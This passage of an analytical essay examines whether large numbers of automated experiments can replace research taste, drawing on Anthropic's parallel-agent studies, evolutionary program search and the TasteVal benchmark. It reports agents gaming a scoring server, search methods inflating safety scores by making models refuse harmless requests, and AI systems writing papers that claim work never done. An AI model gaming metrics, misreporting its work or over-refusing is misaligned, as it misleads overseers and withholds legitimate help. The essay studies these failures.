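But the intermediate scores have to be reliable, because errors compound. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and a lab filters the candidates in three stages. If each stage passes 90 per cent of the good candidates and 10 per cent of the bad ones, about 42 per cent of the survivors will be good. If each stage passes half of the good ones and a quarter of the bad ones, fewer than 1 per cent will be. Adding more weak stages is a poor remedy. In one of Scannell and Bosley's comparisons, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 screened, while three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 found one for every 70.

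### Why parallel trials cannot replace learning

In the first three illustrations, it makes no difference whether the lab runs its trials all at once or one after another, because no trial affects the choice of the next. Real researchers, however, learn from each result. Suppose a researcher has to find a number between 1 and 1,024 and can only ask whether it is higher than some other number. If she asks one question at a time, she needs 10. If she has to write down every question beforehand, she needs 1,023. With two rounds she needs 62, using 31 to narrow the number down to a group of 32 and another 31 to find it. Asking more questions at once lets her finish in fewer rounds, but the total number of questions rises rapidly.

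The example still makes parallel work look better than it often is, because the list of questions is known from the start. The researcher with the sorted documents thought of sorting by length only after she saw the first result. A thousand runs planned that morning would have included this test only by luck.

Sequential work takes time, however, and delay has a cost. Loch and colleagues worked out the cheapest testing plan for a designer who knows that exactly one of her options is right. Suppose there are 100 equally likely options, and waiting for one round of results costs as much as ten tests. She should test 40 options in the first round, then 30, 20 and 10, stopping when she finds the right one. On average this takes 65 tests and two rounds, for a total cost equal to that of 85 tests. Testing everything at once would cost 110, and testing one option at a time about 555. If tests became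 ten times cheaper and waiting cost the same, she should test all 100 at once. If waiting became cheaper instead, she should use more, smaller rounds.

Taste affects this calculation through the probabilities the designer assigns to the options. The first round should test enough of the most likely options to give a 40 per cent chance of success. If the designer has no idea which options are better, that takes 40 tests, but if she has good reason to think that four of them have a combined 40 per cent chance, it takes four.

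AI systems can write code and analyse results quickly, which shortens the wait between rounds and favours sequential work. But they still have to wait for training runs, so a project that needs ten week-long runs in sequence takes ten weeks, even with unlimited hardware for parallel runs. Loch and colleagues found that noisy tests make parallel testing more attractive, because a result that reveals little is hardly worth waiting for. A lab with a poor metric therefore has more reason to test in bulk, even though bulk testing finds less.

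Working in rounds is also more profitable when the lab learns only whether each trial succeeded. With Scherer's 1 per cent chance of success per trial, the most profitable plan over four yearly rounds has up to 264 trials and a 93 per cent chance of success, compared with 108 trials and 66 per cent in a single round. Because the lab stops at the first success, it runs only about 127 trials on average, but the search takes an average of 1.9 years instead of one. Two rounds gave most of the extra profit.

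Parallel work is sometimes the better choice. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a study of weapons development for the United States Air Force, recommends parallel projects when the advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. In one of its examples, which Scherer later re-examined, building two prototype fighter aircraft at once and developing the better one is faster and cheaper than building only one. Building up to three in sequence is cheaper still, at $80.4 million instead of $88 million, but takes about 15 months longer. Small training runs serve as prototypes in AI research, and they usually cost very little compared with the final training run.

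### Where taste comes back

Running many trials can substitute for good taste when each trial takes little time and compute, the metric is sound and intermediate steps can be scored. The nanoGPT speedrun comes close to meeting all three conditions. Each run is short, the metric is the goal itself, and most improvements can be measured one at a time. A lab could search for improvements there with mediocre ideas and a lot of hardware, although the next good idea may still depend on the last result.

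The conditions fail when a lab moves from small models to its largest ones. It can run only a few large trials, so it has to use small runs as a metric without knowing how well they correlate with the results it wants. Someone must decide which small experiment best predicts the large one, and the third illustration suggests that a slightly better decision can help as much as ten times the hardware. That decision takes experimental taste, applied once to the metric rather than many times to the ideas. Scannell and Bosley treat an expert chemist's gut feeling as a test that, like a laboratory assay, can predict outcomes well or badly. Taste and metrics are likewise both ways of predicting which ideas are good, and a lab can rely less on one only if the other predicts well enough.

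It is also hard to verify that a metric was well chosen. Scannell and Bosley note that drug developers never directly measure most of the correlations they depend on. An AI lab could measure some of its own by training large models with dozens of different changes and checking whether the small runs had predicted the results, but that would use up the computing power the small runs were meant to save.

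So the critics of the first premise are partly right. A person with good taste could spend a month choosing a metric and then leave AI systems to search against it for a year. Full automation would require AI systems to choose the metric themselves and notice when it had stopped predicting anything useful. They could not detect that failure from any number of trials scored on the same metric.

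## What teams of parallel research agents have found

In the main trials of automated research so far, a person chose the problem and the metric, and several copies of one AI model searched for solutions in parallel. Each copy, or *agent*, proposed ideas, ran experiments and read the others' results. These trials are the main evidence that a large volume of experiments can replace research taste.

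### Nine agents on one problem

In the best-known trial, which Anthropic published in April 2026 as *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents an alignment problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study this with present models by having a small model teach a larger one. The small model labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the problem is to train the larger model on those labels so that it does as well as if they had all been right.

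The metric is the *performance gap recovered*. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the larger model would be right 80 per cent of the time if trained on correct labels. A training method that gets the larger model to 75 per cent has recovered three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Both models were small, so a training run took less than two hours.

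Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Then they started nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and unlimited access to a server that scored its predictions, and all nine shared a forum and a code store. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

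Some of the successful ideas came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. One that they called "alien" scored 0.75 by training the larger model only on the half of the examples whose labels best fitted how that model already represented the data.

The human baseline was modest, however. Two people spent a week adjusting published methods, while the agents had far more working time and could invent new ones. The agents cheaply beat a small human effort, but the comparison doesn't show how they would have done against researchers who spent months on the problem.

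### The claim that volume can stand in for taste

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), its summary of the study, Anthropic suggested that the volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of taste. Agents that run many cheap experiments could find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have found, or succeed where that researcher would have given up. Wen and colleagues go further, calling it debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity, if taste only means choosing directions that end up scoring well. They add that an elegant idea may lose to a simple one.

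Their definition leaves out much of what taste does, such as helping researchers decide what to measure and whether a gain will last. Even on the narrower definition, the agents did not search blindly. During development, the researchers found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When they could choose their own steps, the agents tested an idea's main assumption with a quick experiment that used little compute before they ran full training.

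The researchers prefer such agents to a search that keeps or drops ideas by score alone, since an idea may score badly only because its training run became unstable. A search by score might then abandon the whole direction, while an agent that reads the training logs can fix the setting and rerun it. The evidence is observations from development runs, not controlled comparisons. But diagnosing a failed run takes experimental taste, so the 0.97 came from volume combined with whatever taste Claude already had.

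The score should be discounted somewhat because the agents could submit as many solutions as they liked, so they were partly optimising against the test. Some also gamed the test, for example by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, keeping the luckiest of many runs or using the scoring server to work out answers. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and concluded that ideas from such a search need testing on entirely new data.

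Results on new data were mixed. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, about twice the human baseline for coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding. It relied on the larger model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

The researchers then tried only one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this idea as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78. The researchers suspect that they adapted it poorly. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they were developed on, as one would expect from a search against an imperfect metric.

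People also chose the problem. Anthropic says it deliberately picked one unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. The company expects evaluation to replace idea generation as the bottleneck in alignment research, in which case researchers would need taste mostly for designing tests. It also hopes better weak-to-strong methods can help train AI systems for work that is harder to score.

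### Were the starting directions human taste?

The researchers also gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction. For example, they told one to use tools for examining a model's internals and another to think about giving training examples different weights. The agents worked out the specific ideas themselves.

Without these hints, nine agents soon crowded into a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They progressed more slowly but still ended with almost three times the human score, which puts them below 0.7. A few sentences from the researchers accounted for much of the directed agents' further gain.

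Whether those sentences count as taste depends on what made them useful. Writing such a list requires knowing the main approaches to a problem and leaving out the hopeless ones, which is a mild form of taste. It doesn't require knowing which approach will win, and these researchers evidently didn't know, since some directions they expected to fail did well. The directions seem to have helped mostly by differing from each other. Comparing the researchers' list with one drawn at random from a textbook would test this, but the study has no such comparison. The closest is a development run in which Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. That worked much worse, partly because the pool was skewed towards self-training and partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed.

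Other research also suggests that a lack of variety holds agents back. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) analysed 11,000 attempts at MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 machine-learning contests in which agents can win medals. They found a correlation of 0.57 between how widely an agent's first few ideas spread over different kinds of model and its share of medals. Much of this could reflect general ability, since the agents fell into two clusters, and those built on stronger models both varied their ideas more and won more medals. To test for cause and effect, the researchers removed the prompts that encourage variety from some agents and asked them for similar ideas instead, and those agents did worse. This is good evidence that reducing variety hurts agents, but weaker evidence that increasing it beyond the usual level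 would help them.

Adding agents may not make research ideas more varied. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that ideas from language models cluster in narrow regions, and suggests that the models may be the cause. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared several systems for generating research ideas. The idea-writing stages of automated "AI scientists" produced the most feasible ideas, but one of these stages also produced the least original ones.

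Prompts may help models produce more varied research ideas. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* examined more than 300,000 ideas from three leading models. Letting the models reason for longer spread their ideas 13 to 36 per cent further apart, and a prompting method designed to produce varied answers did about as well with far less computation. AI judges rated the more varied ideas no less original or feasible. But nobody tested the ideas in experiments, so it remains unknown whether a wider spread includes better ones.

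### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger study in which human guidance mattered less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known faults in language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train the fault out of a small model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program measured how far the attempt had raised the model's score from its untrained level towards a perfect score, as a fraction of that gap, and rejected the attempt if the model's general abilities had clearly suffered.

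The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This result is much better than that of the April trial on Claude Sonnet 4, but it covers only the ten faults and comes from the same automated audit on which the agents were trying to improve scores.

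For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people had to submit an idea without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs after every score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards. The 28 human participants, paid by the hour, may not represent the strongest researchers, since people at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop good ideas.

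The agents' lead over human researchers depends heavily on which results are compared. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. The agents' figure averages the winners of several long searches, while the human figure averages six single proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

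The number of ideas alone could explain a win like this. People offered about four ideas for each fault and the agents about 150. If all the ideas came from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations, so the agents could have had clearly worse ideas on average and still won. The authors propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods in bulk, and people then refine those methods.

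The study also tested whether human ideas make good starting points. In 30 runs the agents began from a researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The longer version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes a further test on jailbreaks, in which five agents each started from a different human idea. These agents tried a wider range of approaches at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

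These results seem to conflict with the April study, where different starting directions helped a lot. The newer agents ran on a better model and began with other AI agents' survey of published methods. The faults were also well studied, and many had an established remedy. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Across the ten faults, the breadth of a search did not correlate with how well it did. So convergence may be harmful only when the literature doesn't already point to a good approach. Neither study separates these explanations.

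The survey of published methods also means that the agents had human help even when nobody gave them an idea. Chen and colleagues say that their test shows only whether a person needs to set the direction, since every agent had read the same literature. On sycophancy, agents without internet access closed 29.4 per cent of the gap with the survey and 20.7 per cent without it. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than these two did, so this is only weak evidence that the survey helped. But published methods are largely ideas that other researchers chose to pursue and that held up in tests, so an agent that starts from them inherits some of those researchers' taste.

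### How much depended on the metric

The August methods transferred better than the April ones, and the design of the metric seems to be a large part of the reason. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and if they failed to improve on even one, their whole score was zero. To see whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document hijack a model. The team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2 per cent on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third, with a score of minus 11.9 per cent. Three teams that each worked on one jailbreak benchmark proposed 1,188 methods in total, but their best methods produced no average improvement on benchmarks the teams had not seen.

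The researchers also had to foresee how a search might go wrong. In week-long runs on two larger models, the highest-scoring methods made the model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. One scored 48, while the best acceptable method scored 21.6. The researchers had included a rule to reject such methods from the start because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe. Without the rule, more searching would have produced a less useful model with a higher score.

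Limits on what the agents could try also mattered more than the number of attempts. In one experiment on sycophancy, agents could use any training data but only the most ordinary training method, in which a model imitates example answers. They proposed more methods than any other team but closed at most 4.5 per cent of the gap, compared with 26.4 per cent for agents free to choose their training method.

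It is also unclear whether the last part of a search improved the methods much. For each of two faults, the researchers tested four methods from different points on the leaderboard with an independent audit that simulates difficult conversations. For deception, a method from the middle of the ranking did as well as the winner. For prompt injection, the middle method gained 6.2 points over the untrained model, and the winner gained 6.6. Four methods per fault are too few to show that further searching stops helping, but the pattern is consistent with a metric that predicts real quality only roughly.

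### Searching by score alone

Evolutionary program search relies on volume more heavily than either of Anthropic's teams did. The best-known system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, keeps a collection of candidate programs, uses language models to change them, scores the results automatically and starts the next round from the best ones. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applied this approach to an old puzzle about how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can contain without forming a forbidden pattern. The method suits such puzzles because a computer can check any proposed grid exactly.

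On problems like these, extra attempts can make up for a weaker model. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, worked on fitting circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It beat AlphaEvolve's published result with three different commercial models. A small open model fell short within the same budget but also beat the result after 50 more rounds.

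Evolutionary search may not be necessary. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, took nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and spent $20 on each method for each problem. One method asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, on four of the nine problems. Another produced programs in several rounds and showed the model a random selection of earlier ones that had run without errors. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget. Both simple methods fell well short on some problems, such as how many spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve had found 593 and neither got beyond 438.

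So generating many candidates and keeping the best works well on these problems, with little need for clever selection. But the results also depended on how people had formulated the problems. On one problem, where lower is better, every method improved the best known value only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of mathematical functions, and every method they tested reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. The search did not propose this change because it could not alter the problem's formulation.

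Hints had a similar effect on the circle problem. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt includes expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre. It reached the best result in all three runs with that advice, but in one of three with a bare description of the task. Crediting the search alone would overlook the effect of the advice.

Noise was also an obstacle when the score was less exact. The same researchers tested automatic searches for good ways to combine several language model calls to solve competition mathematics problems. The searches tended to pick designs that had been lucky in testing, and all the searches did worse on new problems than a hand-written design that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer.

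Most of these successes also depended on trials that took little time and compute. Chen and colleagues say their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one processor. Some faults may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, and measuring them could take many long runs. They therefore expect alignment research to speed up less than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it, to judge when to stop an experiment early, and to identify which quick measurements predict slow results. Those are decisions of experimental taste, so even researchers who have succeeded by running many trials expect to need taste once each trial takes much more time or compute.

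## How well models choose and interpret experiments

Once researchers run out of trials that need little compute, they have to choose which larger experiments to run, and models may already be good at choosing them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts the same kinds of research problem and compared how much computing time they needed to reach the same result. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best expert. *TasteVal* is the finished version of the P-Zero Research evaluation that Lifland cited when he raised his estimate of how fast AI taste improves. It measures only experimental taste, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose every problem and, in the main test, supplied the metric.

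### Separating the researcher from the coder

A model that codes well can make up for poor choices of experiment by getting more done each hour. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore split the work between two AI agents. The *Researcher*, the model under test, describes experiments in words and reads the results, but cannot run code. The *Coder*, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports what happened without interpreting it. Another model rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The human experts used the same Coder.

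The eight tasks are secret so that their solutions don't end up in training data. They include choosing training data, training small language models, predicting which answers people prefer and making a model resist hostile prompts. The researchers published one similar task that they left out of the benchmark. In it, a Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose the 500 million that will best train a small model. The score is the model's loss, averaged equally across the languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so giving Zulu an equal share means repeating the same text more than four times. The Researcher would have to run experiments to find out whether the repetition helps, which documents to drop and in what order to show the rest.

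Each run had 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia processor widely used for AI training, and had to finish within 120 hours. The Researcher ran one experiment at a time and could think as much as it liked between experiments. After each one, it saw a score on a validation set, but its final result came from a test set it never saw.

The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Each model's figure is an average over six runs per task, so the comparison favoured the experts. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt.

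### Taste as hours saved

Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste as a compute multiplier relative to the best expert on each task. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so the researchers compare them at the weaker run's final score. Suppose an expert scores 1 after 40 hours, and a model passes that score after 20 hours and goes on to reach 1.5. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2. When the model is weaker, they measure how soon the expert passed the model's final score. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, meaning the experts needed a little under three hours to match what it achieved in 40.

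A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean reaching it on half the hardware, because extra processors don't allow extra rounds of learning.

Comparing models directly with the experts works poorly when the models are far from expert level. Every run that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier, however bad it is, and a run that overtakes the expert gets no credit for how far ahead it finishes. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5, whichever is closest in release date, and convert the results into expert units. The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from a comparison with Opus 5, and the conversion adds some uncertainty.

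### One ability, two trends

Opus 5.5 has a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to do, and a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (1.72) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (1.60) also scored above the experts, but their intervals include 1. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any single model.

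These experts were probably not the best in the field. With 24 people on eight tasks, the baseline is roughly the best of three people per task. If the recruits were typical of the researchers in the AI Futures Model, the best of three would get about 1.4 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. Opus 5.5 would then get about 3.3 times as much as the median, not far below the 3.7 to 4.35 that the modelers assume for the best researcher in a thousand. The interval around the 3.3 estimate runs from under 2 to over 6, so this is only a rough estimate of how close the model is to the top of the human range.

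| | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The final score in the table is 0 for a crude solution that takes no taste and 1 for the expert's result. It does not account for how long the run took. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0). The final score has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

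The likely reason is that progress slows down within a run. Suppose an expert scores 0.8 after 5 hours, 0.9 after 10 and 1 after 40. A model that scores 0.8 after 40 hours has a multiplier of 5/40, or 0.125. A model that scores 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.25, and one that scores 1 has a multiplier of 1. Between the first model and the last, the score rises by a quarter and the multiplier rises eightfold, because the expert needed 30 of the 40 hours to get from 0.9 to 1. Similarly, in the table, the final score rose 13 per cent from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, while the multiplier rose 2.7-fold.

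Some of the acceleration may therefore come from the shape of these curves. Steady gains in final score save more and more hours as models reach the flat part of the expert's curve, even if the models did not change abruptly in December 2025. Final scores may also have started rising slightly faster. The test for a break in their trend gave the same date, but the evidence was weak and the result could be chance.

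Forecasts of AI progress use the multiplier on the assumption that a researcher who reaches one result in half the time can spend the other half on the next. This holds if another result is always within reach. On TasteVal, the best possible scores are far above what the experts achieved, but models that reached the expert's level in half the time improved on it only slightly in the time they had left.

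The three-month figure also rests on 11 models released in less than a year, a period of about three doublings. It held up when the researchers left out the newest models, changed the yardsticks or chose another date for the break, with typical estimates of 2.5 to 3.0 months. These checks can't show whether the trend will last or whether a different set of eight tasks would have produced it.

### When nobody supplies the metric

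TasteVal's tasks come with a fast, accurate score, whereas researchers at the frontier usually have to build their own measure of progress. To see how much this helped the models, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of the tasks to hide the metric. The Researcher knew that a score existed but not how to compute it, and it could not see the validation set or any results from it. Both models' multipliers fell by more than half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, but with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had been able to see the metric, so the comparison also understates how the models would do against experts who could not.

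Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5, the newer model, was better at deciding what to measure, and the example with imperfect metrics showed that this decision can help more than running ten times as many trials.

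If the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, losing half of it sets the models back by only about three months. Both models lost about the same proportion, so the rate of improvement may be the same with or without a metric, which weakens the case that lacking one will stop research automation. But two models are weak evidence about a rate. The hidden-metric tasks also still had a definite goal and a score that someone could compute, and a researcher has neither when trying to find out whether a new kind of model will be safe or worth two years of work.

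### Checking a result and predicting one

The experts still seemed better at interpreting results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea halfway. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, and the best of them cancelled about five experiments per run, compared with fewer than two for Opus 5.5.

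Fable 5.1 did well despite these habits, probably because the researchers had designed the tasks to have little noise in the score, so a lucky run was rarely misleading. With a noisier metric, a Researcher that never repeats a run would build each new experiment on false findings from the last.

Models also seem to check their work poorly on open problems. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 unsolved problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The systems produced 135 papers, of which about 114 failed a check on scientific integrity. Most of those described work that the system had not done, and some gave figures that contradicted the system's own logs. Weak self-checking was among the most common errors. The exact count is unreliable because GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the nine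 systems, and it wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two thirds of the time. Claiming work that was never done is also a failure of honesty, which better taste would not necessarily fix.

Researchers use taste before an experiment as well as after it, and those who can predict a result don't have to use compute to find it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs, given each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same run. They measured the error as a fraction of the typical change between one score and the next. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61, and no forecaster could get below about 0.21 because repeated runs of the same experiment differ by chance. The best models have an error of around 0.4, about halfway between the two.

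Models' predictions of experimental results have improved slowly, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of the gap in October 2030. Better prediction is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the compute multiplier began doubling every three months. Recent models may have gained more from persistence. After the thirtieth hour, 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's runs improved their solution, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 mostly adjusted the settings of the first solution that worked.

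Models may also use their foresight better when they think longer. In one variant, Jaffe and Sherburn kept Opus 5 from idling during an experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens. It then often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early in advance. It was 1.38 times as efficient with experiment compute and cost 53 per cent more, but the interval for the efficiency gain (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain. If the gain is real, a company short of hardware for experiments could partly compensate by spending more on AI systems' thinking.

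### Known methods in new combinations

The strongest solutions on TasteVal did not contain new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes. *Tuned* submissions followed an existing recipe, *composed* ones combined published methods, *modified* ones changed the structure of a published method, and *invented* ones contained a component not found in the literature. None of the 540 was classed as invented, nor were any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI. Submissions were mostly tuned in runs with a multiplier below 0.5 and mostly composed in better runs.

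Neither the models nor the human experts invented a new method, so the result isn't clear evidence of a limit on AI taste. Of the experts' submissions, 20 per cent tuned known methods, 72 per cent combined them and 8 per cent modified them. Forty hours on one processor may not leave room for invention, or the tasks may not need it. The finding shows that models can match good researchers at combining known methods, but it is little evidence of whether they could invent a new one. Jaffe and Sherburn think progress could slow if further gains come to depend on novel ideas.

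People disagree about how often AI research needs such ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, includes the argument that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI systems that only recombine published methods could do most of AI R&D, though somebody would have to supply the rare new idea.

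The importance of known methods is also a reason to doubt that the compute multiplier measures taste. A Researcher that has absorbed the literature, and can search it during the run, may reach a good recipe quickly without judging experiments especially well. The experts had at most 16 hours to read. Chen and colleagues found hints that agents do better when they start from a survey of published methods. On a problem with no literature, a model might lose more of its advantage than an expert would. But people also acquire much of their taste by reading, so knowledge and taste are hard to separate in anyone.

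Separating taste from coding seems to have been less of a problem. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 when it gave instructions to the Coder, a difference well within chance. When it worked alone, it did about three times as many training runs on the same compute budget but made no more progress.

A broader objection is that the tasks are all easy to verify. Baig and colleagues distinguish between taste in easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify research, and TasteVal tests only the first kind. Scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes, and Jaffe and Sherburn say this may make models look better than they would at the frontier. The models in TasteVal also never chose what to research, although the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, describe the result as a doubling of AI's ability to direct its own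 research.

### The next step in real projects

Anthropic has tested models on decisions from its own research instead of designed tasks. Between January and March 2026, its researchers used Claude Code on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. In these sessions, the company found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The step from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, was judged better 51 per cent of the time. For Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent.

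Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like, because it deliberately picked moments when the human choice could have been better. This selection favours the models even if their judgment is no better than the researcher's. Some of the human choices were probably reasonable bets that turned out badly, and a different suggestion looks better in hindsight. The judge also knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, so any problems with it went unseen.

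Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. This shows that the judge doesn't simply favour other Claude models. It also gives some idea of how the models would compare with researchers across all decisions. If every decision were either poor or strong, and the models won 64 per cent of the poor ones and 20 per cent of the strong ones, they would win half overall only if more than two thirds of the researchers' decisions were poor.

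Opus 4.5's results depended heavily on the test. It beat the researcher about half the time at the moments Anthropic chose, but on TasteVal the best expert could match its final result with about an eighth of the compute. Spotting a better step when a colleague has gone astray takes less skill than choosing every step of a project.

The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence than either figure alone, because all the models were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, chance alone could shift each figure by eight or nine points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but TasteVal also shows improvement. Anthropic thinks humans are still better at deciding which results to trust, recognising dead ends and choosing which problems matter, which largely matches the TasteVal transcripts.

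Models do far better when the decision comes with an immediate score. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how much room for improvement the starting program has, so they don't translate into faster research. But they come from the same company and nearly the same months as the 64 per cent result on the next-step test, and the contrast suggests that a model's apparent skill depends heavily on whether it can try an idea and see the score.

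### What the measurements do to forecasts

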